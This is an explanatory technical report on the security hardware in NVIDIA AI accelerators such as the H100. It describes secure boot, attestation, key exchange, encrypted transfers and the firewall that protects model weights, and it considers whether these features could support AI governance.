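# Cryptographic security modules in AI training chips: what they protect and whether they could support governance

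## What is a security module in an AI chip, and whom is it meant to stop?

A cryptographic security module is hardware that stores secret keys and uses them to encrypt data, check software or sign statements. Many AI accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic of training and running AI models, now contain such a module next to their computing circuits. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the most public information is available about those made by the American company NVIDIA. On an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, the security hardware checks the firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. It also gives a remote party evidence of the chip's identity and what it is running, and keeps others on the same machine from reading the code and data inside the chip.

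These features arrived over several generations. NVIDIA says it has authenticated GPU firmware since its V100 chip. The Turing and Ampere generations added encrypted firmware and a way to revoke old versions, and the Hopper generation, whose best-known product is the H100, added the hardware that the later checks depend on. Hopper also brought the first commercial system for hiding a GPU's work from the rest of the machine, which NVIDIA opened to early users in July 2023. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the system's primary target as inference, the running of a finished model, on rented cloud computers. Some researchers in AI governance want to use the same parts to let an outside party check or limit what people do with the chips.

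### The server around the chip

An accelerator works inside a server, called the host, which supplies everything it computes on. The host's central processor runs the operating system, fetches files and hands work to the GPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), an outside analysis of NVIDIA's protections, used a typical Hopper-generation machine with two 84-core AMD processors and eight H100s. Each H100 had 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the GPU's computing circuits. A connection called PCIe carries data between the processor and the GPU, and NVLink, NVIDIA's own connection, carries it between GPUs.

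Servers have grown since then. *Secure AI*, a product page from the server maker Supermicro, lists a server with eight GPUs of 288 gigabytes each and a rack that joins 72 GPUs to 36 CPUs. NVIDIA now treats the rack, rather than the server, as the main unit of an AI system. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up about a terabyte, which is the memory of thirteen H100s or four of the newer GPUs. Large models are therefore split across chips, which constantly pass data to each other.

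Several layers of software lie between a customer's program and this hardware. On a rented machine, the program usually runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A program called the hypervisor creates the virtual machines and divides the hardware among them. The host's operating system and boot firmware are beneath the hypervisor. Most data-centre servers also have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer with its own network connection that lets technicians take control of the whole machine remotely. *Technology brief*, from the Swiss national cybersecurity centre (NCSC), points out that an application is only secure if all the layers beneath it are. On an ordinary server, an administrator with enough privileges can read anything in the memory of a customer's virtual machine.

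### Where the weights are

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on preventing weight theft, describes how a competitor could reuse stolen weights, adapt them or sell access to them at almost no additional cost. It argues that running a model exposes the weights in a different way from training it. Training tends to happen on purpose-built, tightly controlled clusters, while a company that serves a finished model may spread identical copies across rented accelerators in many places and leave them there for millions of requests.

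Security engineers distinguish between data at rest, in transit and in use. Model weights are at rest in a file on a disk, in transit when they move over a network, and in use when they are in the memory of a machine that is computing with them. This section also counts weights crossing PCIe from processor to GPU as in transit. Encrypting disks and network traffic is routine. Protecting data in use is harder, because a GPU needs its code and data in plaintext (unencrypted) in its own memory to work on them. Without special protection, the weights, the user's prompts and the model's answers are also in plaintext in the host's memory and on the links between chips, where disk encryption does not protect them. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the people who could then read them include anyone who controls the hypervisor or the host's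 operating system, another customer on the machine who has gained enough privileges, and anyone with physical access to it.

### The cryptography

A security module relies mainly on four tools. The first is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, often called its fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the file produces a very different fingerprint, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. A short list of fingerprints can therefore stand in for many megabytes of firmware.

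Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble data. It is fast enough for hardware to apply to everything that enters or leaves a chip. NVIDIA's GPUs use a common form called AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes two gaps that encryption alone would leave. First, an attacker who cannot read a message can still corrupt it, so AES-GCM attaches an authentication tag, which the receiver recomputes with its own copy of the key. If the two tags differ, decryption fails. Second, an attacker could record a valid message and send it again later, so the sender and receiver each keep a counter that changes the encryption of every message. A repeated message no longer matches the receiver's count.

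Symmetric encryption requires both parties to hold the same key, which is hard to arrange if they have never met. Public-key cryptography avoids this problem by using a pair of keys, a private one that the owner keeps secret and a public one that the owner shares. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the private key, but nobody without the private key can forge one. Related mathematics lets two parties agree on a shared secret without revealing it to an eavesdropper who records their messages. The NVIDIA driver and the GPU use such an exchange to set up their symmetric keys.

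A signature proves little to someone who does not know whose public key verifies it. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device or organisation. The signer may need a certificate too, which creates a chain leading up to a root certificate that the checker already has and accepts. For an NVIDIA GPU, the root belongs to NVIDIA, so trust in the chip's identity depends entirely on trusting NVIDIA. Anyone who stole or commandeered the company's signing keys could certify a fake chip as genuine.

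### From a root of trust to a confidential virtual machine

Chip makers use the same kind of chain to check firmware, in a process called secure boot. The chain starts with the root of trust, the hardware and unchangeable code that everyone must simply trust because every later check depends on it. When the chip powers on, the root of trust checks the maker's signature on the first piece of firmware and runs it only if the signature is valid. That piece then checks the next one in the same way.

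Secure boot protects the chip, but a distant customer needs attestation to check what firmware it loaded. As the firmware loads, the chip records fingerprints of it and of important settings, then signs the list with a key that only the chip holds. The party checking the list, called the verifier, confirms the signature, follows the certificates up to the maker's root, and compares each fingerprint with the reference values, a list of correct fingerprints signed by the maker. The two mechanisms catch different problems. For example, an old firmware version with a known flaw may still carry a genuine signature and pass secure boot, but a verifier can see the version in the attestation and reject the chip.

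The customer usually wants to find a trusted execution environment (TEE) at the other end, which is an area of a processor that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. In *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), the Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body that standardises these terms, requires a TEE to provide some assurance that outsiders cannot read or alter the data in use inside it, or alter its code. It defines confidential computing as protecting data in use by computing in a hardware-based TEE that can attest to itself. An isolated area that cannot attest does not qualify, because the customer could not tell it from an imitation.

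The kind of TEE that matters most for AI is the confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a temporary key unique to that machine, so the hypervisor can still schedule it and supply its resources but cannot read its contents. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP and Intel's is called TDX. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, which describes AMD's version, compares the customer to a tenant who expects the landlord not to put cameras in the bedroom. NVIDIA's GPU protection requires a processor feature such as SEV-SNP or TDX. In what this report calls confidential mode, the GPU shuts out the host and exchanges encrypted data with a confidential virtual machine, so that the two form one protected area.

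NVIDIA describes how a model developer could use the combination to place a model on a customer's premises. The developer ships the weights encrypted. A key-release service checks the attestation from the customer's machine and sends the key directly into the protected memory only if everything matches. The customer can then run the model but cannot copy it, and the developer never sees the customer's prompts.

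### One module, many parts

An AI accelerator's security functions are more scattered than those of an ordinary computer, which often has a single component for them. That component, the Trusted Platform Module, protects keys and signs with them but cannot run arbitrary programs. The US standards agency's definition, in NIST's *cryptographic module*, covers the scattered case too, because a module is whatever set of hardware, software and firmware carries out approved cryptographic functions inside a defined boundary. For the H100, that boundary encloses the whole GPU. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement from the consultancy that helped NVIDIA through certification, reports that the chip passed validation under the US standard FIPS 140-3 at Level 2, the second-lowest of four levels, with certificate number 5446. Judging by the dates of neighbouring numbers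 in atsec's *Cryptographic Testing*, a testing laboratory's list, the certificate was issued in late July or early August 2026.

The boundary contains a device key that NVIDIA burns into the silicon during manufacture, several small security processors with their own firmware, and encryption circuits in the engines that copy data in and out of the GPU. Firewalls block the host from most of the GPU's control registers and from the protected part of its memory. NVIDIA has published the source code of some of the surrounding software but keeps most of the rest closed, so Gu and colleagues inferred what many of the parts do by intercepting the traffic between NVIDIA's drivers and the chip and comparing it with patents. Much of what outsiders know about the inside of these modules is inferred in similar ways.

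### Whom it is meant to stop

A threat model lists the attackers a system should withstand and those it ignores. In their threat model for NVIDIA's confidential mode, Gu and colleagues assume an adversary who controls the host's boot firmware, operating system and hypervisor, can read the host's memory, and can record or alter anything that crosses PCIe. This adversary may also reach the GPU through the management controller, try to load other firmware onto it, reassign it to another virtual machine or pull it out of its slot. The customer's code and data should stay secret and unaltered despite all of this.

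The threat model leaves out two kinds of attack. One is denial of service, since whoever runs the host can always switch it off. The other is opening the chip's package to probe its internal wiring or the HBM, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. This second exclusion matters a lot because the HBM holds the AI model in plaintext.

Official documents disagree about attacks that fall between reading PCIe traffic with software and cutting open a chip package. In one such attack, someone fits an interposer, a device that sits between two components and records the signals passing between them. Nertney and Mandakolathur name protection against interposers on PCIe and on the processor's memory as a goal, and the Confidential Computing Consortium also counts monitoring such links as an attack to defend against. But NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, from June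 2026, promises less than the 2025 white paper did. It excludes physical attacks, with no exception for simple ones, and flaws in the customer's own code inside the virtual machine. It also excludes side channels, which are indirect signals, such as timing or power draw, that reveal a secret. For example, if a chip does one extra step for every 1 in a key, someone measuring its power consumption may be able to work out the key.

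The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, accepts that the technology makes attacks harder but judges it too weak against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted, active attack. It recommends that customers who fear such an attack from their provider find one they trust or use their own hardware under physical guard. This is compatible with the Consortium's modest aim of making attacks by a machine's operator uneconomic. The Consortium concedes that states may weigh the costs and benefits differently.

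All these documents address the same conflict. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes it as a three-way conflict between the owner of a model, the owner of the data that goes into it and the company that runs the machines, none of whom wants to rely on the others' good behaviour. Where an AI developer runs its own dedicated hosts, NVIDIA treats the infrastructure's owner as untrusted but the developer's host software and administrators as trusted. A regulator or treaty inspector might want to check that same developer, and letting an outsider check a machine's owner is a different task from protecting a customer from the machine's operator.

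## How does a chip start safely and prove what it is?

A customer and an inspector would rely on the same basic evidence from an NVIDIA GPU, a signed list of the firmware and settings it is running. The list can be trusted only if the chip started safely, because an attacker who got their own firmware running early enough could make the chip sign anything.

### Starting an H100

The H100 uses three security processors during start-up: the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and the Secure Processor, which NVIDIA calls SEC2. Some boards also have a separate security chip, which Gu and colleagues identify as Microchip's CEC1736. An NVIDIA engineer wrote on the company's developer forum that the separate chip starts first, followed by the FSP, the GSP and then SEC2.

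The external chip controls the flash memory that stores the board's firmware, and it checks the FSP's firmware before loading it. The FSP then checks the same firmware with code in its boot ROM, memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. On a board without the external chip, the FSP's check is the only one, and the root of trust is inside the GPU. When both are present, the engineer considers the external chip more fundamental because it starts first.

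The host's operator chooses whether the GPU will run in confidential mode. According to *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a talk by engineers from NVIDIA and Microsoft, the host writes the choice to a small memory chip on the board and then resets the GPU. On reset, the GPU's firmware wipes its memory and any leftover keys, sets up a firewall against the host, and only then switches on PCIe, so the host cannot read what the previous customer left behind. Changing the mode takes another reset, which wipes the GPU again.

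The GSP manages the GPU's resources. It gets its firmware from the NVIDIA driver, so NVIDIA can update the firmware with each driver release. In confidential mode, the driver runs inside the customer's virtual machine. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP has already finished its own secure boot by the time the driver loads. The driver sends the FSP a message with the memory address of a first piece of GSP firmware, its SHA-384 fingerprint, a signature and the public key for checking that signature. Because the public key arrives with the signature, the check shows that the firmware came from NVIDIA only if the FSP can recognise NVIDIA's key independently. The documentation does not explain how the FSP does this.

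Gu and colleagues traced the next steps in the driver's code. The firmware starts out in ordinary system memory, which the host can alter. The FSP copies the first piece and verifies its signature, and then that piece can run. The first piece sets aside memory on the GPU, copies in the GSP's main firmware, checks it and starts it. Copying before checking matters because the host could otherwise swap in different firmware between the check and the launch.

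Once the GSP is running, it agrees on a shared secret with the driver, and both derive all their encryption keys from that secret. The startup order the forum engineer described implies that the GSP then starts SEC2, which checks and decrypts incoming data and commands. Gu and colleagues could not observe that step because it happens inside the chip.

Nertney and Mandakolathur add that hardware stops anyone from modifying the loaded firmware until the next reset. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that NVIDIA does not support downgrading HGX Hopper systems from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. That wording leaves open whether the hardware would block a downgrade.

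### Two keys and five certificates

Each H100 has a device key, also called its identity key, which is the private half of a unique key pair. NVIDIA stores this key in the chip's fuses, tiny circuits that can be set only once, and keeps the public half to issue a certificate for the device. Outsiders have to trust that NVIDIA keeps no copy of the private half.

According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU signs its reports with a second key pair, the attestation key, rather than with this device key. It creates the attestation key by mixing the fused secret with fingerprints of certain firmware, so the key changes whenever that firmware does. If an attacker uses a flaw in one version to steal the attestation key, chips running NVIDIA's fixed version will have a different key, which the attacker cannot work out as long as the fused secret has stayed hidden.

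A chain of five certificates links a report to NVIDIA. The first certifies the attestation key and is signed with the device key. The second is the device identity certificate, which identifies the individual GPU. A provisioner certificate and a model certificate come next, and the last is NVIDIA's root certificate, which is signed with its own key.

The verifier gets the first two certificates from the GPU and the other three from the driver. It then replaces the driver's copy of the root with one it already has. Otherwise, someone who had tampered with the driver could supply a complete set of forged certificates, including the root, and every signature would pass verification.

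### Which processor signs the report?

Public sources disagree about which of the three processors signs attestation messages. The slides by Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud show the identity-key fuses beside the FSP. Gu and colleagues report that the FSP handles attestation according to the talk, but SEC2 does according to NVIDIA's patents. They think SEC2 is more likely and write that only SEC2 can read the device key. But the forum engineer describes two isolated partitions in the GSP's firmware, one that handles the attestation messages and another that signs them.

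For the H100, the GSP looks like the best-supported answer. The engineer's description is the most specific, and it fits the certificates that Gu and colleagues extracted. In those, the device identity certificate corresponds to the GSP's boot ROM, which is hard to reconcile with Gu and colleagues' view that only SEC2 can reach the device key.

Gu and colleagues argue that the answer makes no difference to security, because users must trust both the FSP and SEC2 anyway. This is fair from a customer's point of view, but the answer matters more to someone estimating how hard the attestation key would be to steal. A processor that runs more code and exchanges more messages with the outside gives an attacker more potential flaws to exploit.

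The start-up sequence may also have changed with Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. Gu and colleagues found code in NVIDIA's driver suggesting that SEC2 can now start the GSP much as the FSP does, and they interpret this as NVIDIA moving early security functions into SEC2. The Linux kernel documentation describes only one route for Hopper and Blackwell, which goes through the FSP and does not use SEC2, although SEC2 started the chain on the older Ampere chips. Both accounts could be right if NVIDIA's driver supports two routes and the newer Linux driver, nova-core, uses only one.

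Blackwell systems can also have more parts to check. In the switch systems of its GB200 racks, NVIDIA gives each attesting component its own identity key and certificate chain. Depending on the component, the key is in an external security chip, a root of trust inside the component, or a Trusted Platform Module.

### Checking one GPU

Suppose a company has rented a confidential virtual machine with one H100 and wants to check the GPU before loading its model. The company runs a verifier inside the virtual machine. The verifier fetches the GPU's certificate chain, replaces the root certificate with its own copy, and checks each signature.

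The verifier then asks NVIDIA whether any of the certificates has been revoked, which NVIDIA might do after learning that someone had extracted a device's key. NVIDIA answers "good", "revoked" or "unknown" for each certificate. The host carries this traffic and could replay a "good" answer from before the revocation, so the verifier can include a random number in its request and check that the signed answer contains it. The sample command in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* turns off both the random number and the check on the answer's signature. That is fine for testing, but a customer who copied the command into a real system would have no protection against a forged or outdated answer.

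If the certificates pass, the verifier requests the attestation report. The request contains a nonce, a random number that the verifier generates for this request and will not reuse. An example nonce in NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* is 32 bytes long, which allows 2^256 possible values. The GPU includes the nonce in the report it signs.

The nonce prevents a dishonest host from reusing an old report. Without it, the host could save a report made while the GPU was running approved firmware, load different firmware, and answer every later request with the saved copy. The signature would be valid and all the fingerprints would match. But a saved report contains the wrong nonce for a new request, and changing the nonce would invalidate the signature. The host also can't collect reports in advance, because there are too many possible nonces. A correct nonce shows that a genuine GPU has just signed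 the report, but not that the GPU is in the customer's machine, so a verifier may accept a report from a GPU elsewhere.

The verifier checks the report's signature with the public key in the attestation certificate. It also checks that a firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report, to confirm that the key belongs to the firmware the GPU reports running. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes one such identifier on another NVIDIA chip, the BlueField-3, as a fingerprint of the hardware configuration and the first replaceable firmware. The GPU's identifier probably works similarly.

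The verifier then reads the report's 64 measurement records, each with a fingerprint of a component such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. The report also identifies the GPU's driver package and its VBIOS, the firmware stored in the board's flash memory. The verifier uses these details to download two files of reference values from NVIDIA, one for the driver package and one for the VBIOS. It checks the files' signatures, again with its own copy of the root certificate, and combines the files into one list of allowed values. It also checks that the two files do not both define a value for the same record. A single mismatch between the report and the list means the GPU is not in the expected state.

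If everything matches, the customer can switch the GPU to its "ready" state. The GPU accepts programs only in this state. NVIDIA's verifier can make the switch if it has administrator rights in the virtual machine. When the Athens security firm CENSUS tested H100s on Google's cloud for *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), it had to repeat the switch after every reboot. It also found that the attestation report does not show whether the GPU is ready.

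The ready state helps customers who might otherwise forget to check the GPU, but it would be a weak control over the customers themselves, because they run the virtual machine and decide whether to make the switch. Neither Gu and colleagues nor CENSUS describes the GPU itself refusing the switch until an outside party approves the report.

### What the report covers

Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list the kinds of information that an H100 measures:

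| Kind of information | Examples |
|---|---|
| Hardware settings fixed at manufacture | Fuses that control debugging, confidential mode and the revocation of old firmware |
| Firmware from the board's flash memory | Signatures of the firmware, tables for initialising the device |
| Firmware supplied by the driver | Signatures of code for the security processors |
| Settings made during start-up | PCIe firewall, state of the debugging interfaces |
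| Settings made while the GPU is running | Production or development mode, isolation between confidential environments |
| Descriptive information | Driver and VBIOS versions, product variant, size of the secure memory, event log |

NVIDIA offers a development mode in which the driver handles data as it would in confidential mode, but the protections are off. A customer's program would run normally in either mode, so a dishonest host could choose development mode without disrupting the program. The report shows which mode is on, so the customer can detect this. Some of the other measurements can change after start-up, so a report describes the chip only at the time it was made, but the customer can ask for a new one at any time.

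None of this describes the customer's work. The current version of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 results that a verifier can return for each GPU, including the hardware model, the device's identifier, the status of each certificate, the firmware versions and whether secure boot and debugging are on. No entry identifies an AI model, a program or a dataset, so a GPU could produce the same passing result whether it was serving a small chatbot or training a large model. Attesting the workload itself requires additional mechanisms.

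The report does not cover the driver on the processor side either, although it includes "driver" measurements. A developer discovered this by accident and described it in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum. They had modified the driver's kernel module, the part that runs inside the operating system, and the GPU still passed attestation. According to the reply, the measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly.

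This gap is serious because the driver holds the keys for all encrypted traffic with the GPU. CENSUS warns that a malicious driver could interfere with the set-up of those keys while the GPU's own report showed no problem. The customer has to detect this through the processor's attestation, which can cover the virtual machine's software, including the driver.

CENSUS built a procedure that joins the two attestations. The customer sends a nonce to the virtual machine, which creates a new key pair and a certificate. The processor's attestation then includes the nonce and a fingerprint of the certificate. After checking these, the customer opens an encrypted connection that uses the same certificate, which shows that the virtual machine at the other end is the one the processor attested. That virtual machine attests the GPU and passes on the result, and the customer uploads the work over the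 same connection. The virtual machine generates the nonce for the GPU, so the customer can trust the GPU's result only after establishing that the virtual machine runs trustworthy software.

### NVIDIA's attestation services

A verifier needs up-to-date information from NVIDIA, which runs three online services. One publishes the reference values and another reports revoked certificates. The third, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, does the comparison for customers. It takes a GPU's evidence and returns a signed result that other software can check. NVIDIA opened this service for the H100 in July 2023 and added support for Blackwell in January 2025. According to NVIDIA, the service runs in an attested secure environment.

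A customer who uses the remote service also accepts NVIDIA's policy on what should pass. Until December 2024, the service approved GPUs with pre-release drivers, even though NVIDIA had marked the certificates for those drivers' reference values as "on hold". Since then, it has rejected such GPUs unless the customer asks for an exception.

Running the verifier locally gives the customer more control, but NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that the verifier still contacts the other two services. Customers can store the data on their own network using Trust Outpost. But a stored copy goes out of date, so a verifier could keep accepting a GPU whose certificate NVIDIA has since revoked. Another company's service may not check the GPU independently. For example, Intel's Trust Authority can check the processor and the GPU in one request, but it forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA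 and returns NVIDIA's result.

NVIDIA also sets the terms of access. In 2025 it announced that all three services would require an account key from 15 August, and that it would slow down requests without one. Its September 2026 terms require a paid licence for commercial use of confidential computing, although development use is free. A cloud company that stores attestation results for its customers must publish how often it refreshes them and may not stop customers from going to NVIDIA directly. NVIDIA collects IP addresses and GPU identities, and says it deletes the data when it no longer needs it to run, secure and fix the service.

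A regulator could run its own verifier and store its own copies of NVIDIA's data, but it would still be comparing GPUs with fingerprints that NVIDIA chose and signed. A matching fingerprint shows that the firmware is the version NVIDIA approved, but does not show what that firmware does. Outsiders can check more when the source code is published. CENSUS rebuilt the Intel program that signs the processor's attestations and got the expected fingerprint, but could not do the same for Intel's TDX module. Most of NVIDIA's GPU firmware is closed source, unlike the Caliptra root-of-trust design, so outsiders cannot repeat that test on the code that starts an H100 and signs its reports.

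## How are weights and data shielded while the chip is working?

Once a processor and its GPU have passed attestation, a model's owner can let the weights onto the machine. Suppose a company wants to run a 60-gigabyte model on a rented server with one H100, and does not trust the server's administrators. The weights file is protected differently at each step as it moves from the server's disk, through the processor's memory and across PCIe, to the GPU's memory.

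### Releasing the key

The file arrives encrypted, and a key-release service, or key broker, holds the key until the machine passes attestation. Software inside the confidential virtual machine collects evidence from the processor and the GPU and sends it to the broker. NVIDIA's *Attestation* gives Trustee as an example of such a broker. The key has to travel over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine, or the host could copy it. The owner also has to control the broker, because whoever runs it can give the key to any machine.

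Model developers are also interested in this arrangement. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* lists model weight security as one of two main reasons to adopt it.

The key is safe only if everything that handles the decrypted model is also inside the attested boundary. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* applies this rule to any component that can access the weights, prompts, answers or the model's intermediate results. For example, a monitoring tool on the host that received copies of users' prompts would break the protection, even if every attestation had passed.

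According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, attestation is usually a one-time step at start-up, so it adds no delay to individual requests. One check can cover a long session because changing the GPU's mode or firmware requires a reset, which wipes its memory. But the broker cannot take back a key, so if someone found a serious flaw in the firmware a week later, a virtual machine that already had the key could keep using the key.

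The virtual machine uses the key to decrypt the file into its private memory. The processor encrypts this memory with its own key, so the weights are in plaintext only inside the processor. An attacker who broke into the virtual machine could take the decrypted weights before they reached the GPU.

### Agreeing on a secret with the GPU

The GPU has neither of these keys, so the driver and the GPU need to create their own. They use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that lets a device prove its identity and open an encrypted session. The driver starts the session from inside the virtual machine, and the GPU System Processor (GSP) responds.

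Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the central step as a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties create a shared secret over a connection that others can read. A toy version starts with two public numbers, 23 and 5. The driver picks a secret number, 6, divides 5^6 (15,625) by 23, and sends the remainder, 8. The GPU picks 7 as its secret number, divides 5^7 by 23, and sends the remainder, 17. The driver then raises 17 to the power 6, and the GPU raises 8 to the power 7. When each divides its result by 23, both get a remainder of 12, which is the shared secret. The remainders match because each side has in effect calculated 5^(6×7).

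The host sees 23, 5, 8 and 17, but not 6, 7 or 12. With numbers this small, it could find the secrets by trial and error. Real exchanges use numbers so large that no known method would let an ordinary computer find them in a useful time.

The key exchange alone does not show who is at the other end, so the host could agree on one secret with the driver and another with the GPU, then decrypt and re-encrypt everything that passed between them. SPDM prevents this by having the GPU sign the exchange with a certified key that the host does not have.

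Gu and colleagues traced 44 session keys that the driver and an H100 derive from the shared secret:

| Part of the GPU | What the keys protect | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Commands and replies (2), memory transfers (2), reports of memory errors (2) | 6 |
| SEC2 | Work from the customer's programs (2), work from the driver (2), commands to erase memory (2) | 6 |
| Eight copy engines | Data going to and from the GPU, with separate keys for programs and the driver (4 per engine) | 32 |

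Separate keys limit what an attacker can do with a recorded message. For example, because each direction has its own key, the host cannot pass off a message from the GPU to the driver as one from the driver to the GPU.

Unlike the other parts, SEC2 can decrypt and check data but cannot encrypt it. All six of its keys therefore protect messages going into the GPU. In each of the three pairs, one key encrypts data and the other signs commands that do not need to be secret. Gu and colleagues found that the driver does not yet use one of the two keys for memory-erasing commands. They suspect NVIDIA intends to encrypt those commands in future.

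### Encrypting each message

The copy engines protect data with AES-GCM. AES, the cipher it is built on, scrambles blocks of 16 bytes. For each message, AES-GCM takes the secret key K and a 96-bit number called an initialisation vector (IV). It uses AES to scramble the IV together with the block's position i, which produces 16 random-looking bytes. It then combines these with the block of plaintext P_i to get the encrypted block C_i:

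C_i = P_i ⊕ AES_K(IV, i)

The symbol ⊕ means that each plaintext bit flips if the matching random-looking bit is 1. The receiver has the same key, so it can generate the same random-looking bits and reverse the flips.

Without an authentication tag, data encrypted this way is easy to tamper with. If the host flipped one bit of the encrypted weights, the same bit would flip in the decrypted weights, which could change the model without anyone noticing. The tag exposes the change, because the host cannot produce a valid tag for an altered message without the key.

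The sender must also never use the same IV twice with the same key. If it did, the random-looking bytes would be identical for both messages and would cancel out:

C_i ⊕ C′_i = P_i ⊕ P′_i

An attacker who already knew one of the messages, perhaps because it came from a public model, could then work out the other.

The counters that stop replayed messages also prevent repeated IVs. Channels that use the same copy engine share its keys, but each channel keeps its own IV for each direction and increases it after every message. The receiver ignores any IV sent with a message and uses its own count. If the host records message 57 and resends it when message 58 is due, the GPU uses the IV for message 58, the tags don't match, and the GPU rejects the message. The same check detects when the host has dropped or reordered messages.

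NVIDIA (2025) warned in its August release notes that an H100 can run out of initialization vectors (IVs), after which transfers fail. A 96-bit IV has about 8 × 10^28 possible values, enough to last around 2.5 trillion years at a billion messages a second. The warning would make sense if only part of the IV counts messages and the rest identifies the channel, but NVIDIA does not explain it in the notes.

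The solution is to replace the keys before the IVs run out. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's software does this automatically. But according to the release notes from the same month, this did not yet work on Blackwell GPUs or in the mode that joins eight Hopper GPUs. Customers using that Hopper mode had to restart the virtual machine to get new keys. NVIDIA also warned them that someone recording the traffic could collect a lot of data encrypted with a single key and try to break the encryption.

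### Through the staging buffer

A GPU normally fetches data directly from the server's memory, without involving the processor in each transfer. In confidential mode it cannot, because the processor blocks all outside devices from the virtual machine's private memory. The virtual machine and the GPU therefore exchange data through a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both can reach. The host can read this buffer too, so any secret data in it must be encrypted.

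The weights move from the virtual machine to the GPU in pieces. Software in the virtual machine encrypts each piece with one of the copy engine's keys and puts it in the staging buffer. The copy engine fetches the piece, checks the tag, decrypts it and writes the plaintext to the protected region of the GPU's memory. Prompts take the same route. The model's answers go the other way, so the copy engine encrypts them and the virtual machine decrypts them.

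The evidence for this route is good but incomplete. NVIDIA documents it, and Gu and colleagues saw the software that runs customers' programs fetch the copy-engine keys and call standard encryption functions. But that software is closed source, so they could not trace the weights along the whole route and labelled part of their account as speculation. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, confirmed that the processor does part of the encryption by turning off its built-in AES instructions, which cut the transfer rate from 40.4 to 5.5 gigabytes per second.

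The GPU's commands also need protection, because the GPU reads them from lists in memory, and a host that could edit these lists could change what the GPU does with the weights. In confidential mode, the most sensitive lists are in the protected region, where the host cannot change them. The driver cannot write there directly either, so it needs another way to deliver the first commands.

Gu and colleagues worked out how NVIDIA's memory-management driver solves this. The driver sends SEC2 fixed commands that are signed but not encrypted. SEC2 checks the signature and sets up 16 launch channels with their lists in the protected region. Each channel's first instruction is fixed and decrypts the next batch of commands into the protected region. The GPU then runs that batch. Later commands can therefore arrive encrypted, although the host can still read some surrounding information, such as queue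 positions.

Encrypting data and copying it through the staging buffer slows down transfers. Blackwell GPUs also support a faster method, in which hardware encrypts the PCIe link and the GPU gets direct access to the virtual machine's memory. The host processor and any switch between it and the GPU must also support this method. Nertney and Mandakolathur described it as a future alternative in August 2025, and Yin and Wang still left it for later work in May 2026.

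### What the firewall blocks

In ordinary mode, the host can read the weights out of the GPU, because PCIe gives it access to the GPU's memory and its control registers, the small storage locations that hold the chip's settings and status. Encrypting the traffic would achieve little if the host could still do this in confidential mode, so a firewall blocks this access to the protected region of memory and hides most of the registers.

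Gu and colleagues tested how much of the H100's register space confidential mode hides from the host. Their program acted as a hostile host and read the entire 16-megabyte space four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a nonzero value and 80.25% returned an error. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero and 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, returned a nonzero value.

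The zeros also make the chip harder to study, because an attacker cannot tell a hidden register from an empty address. NVIDIA leaves some registers open so that the host can manage the GPU, but it has not published what the 1,042 fields contain. Gu and colleagues have asked NVIDIA why the fields need to be readable. Their scan did not test whether the host could write to any register, which could be more dangerous than reading one.

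NVIDIA also restricts other routes into the chip. The server's management controller can read only basic information about the GPU's health, and a hardware debugging connection called JTAG stops working in confidential mode. NVIDIA turns off the GPU's performance counters too, which record how the chip is used and could reveal what a program is doing.

NVIDIA adapted the GPU's protected memory region from a system for protecting films, which stored decoded video in an isolated part of the GPU's memory. Once a compute unit uses the protected region, the hardware blocks it from all other memory, and any attempt to access that memory causes an error. A customer's program can move data out of the region only through a copy engine, which encrypts it. A faulty program therefore cannot accidentally write the weights to memory that the host can read.

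### Is the GPU's memory encrypted?

The compute units need the weights in plaintext, but the chip could encrypt them whenever it stores them in HBM. This would help most against an attacker who opened the package and tapped the connections between the GPU and its memory. It would probably help less against software attacks, because a flaw that let the host read HBM through the GPU's memory controller could give the host decrypted data.

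The H100 does not encrypt its HBM. NVIDIA's engineers considered the memory safe from common physical tools such as interposers because it is inside the GPU's package.

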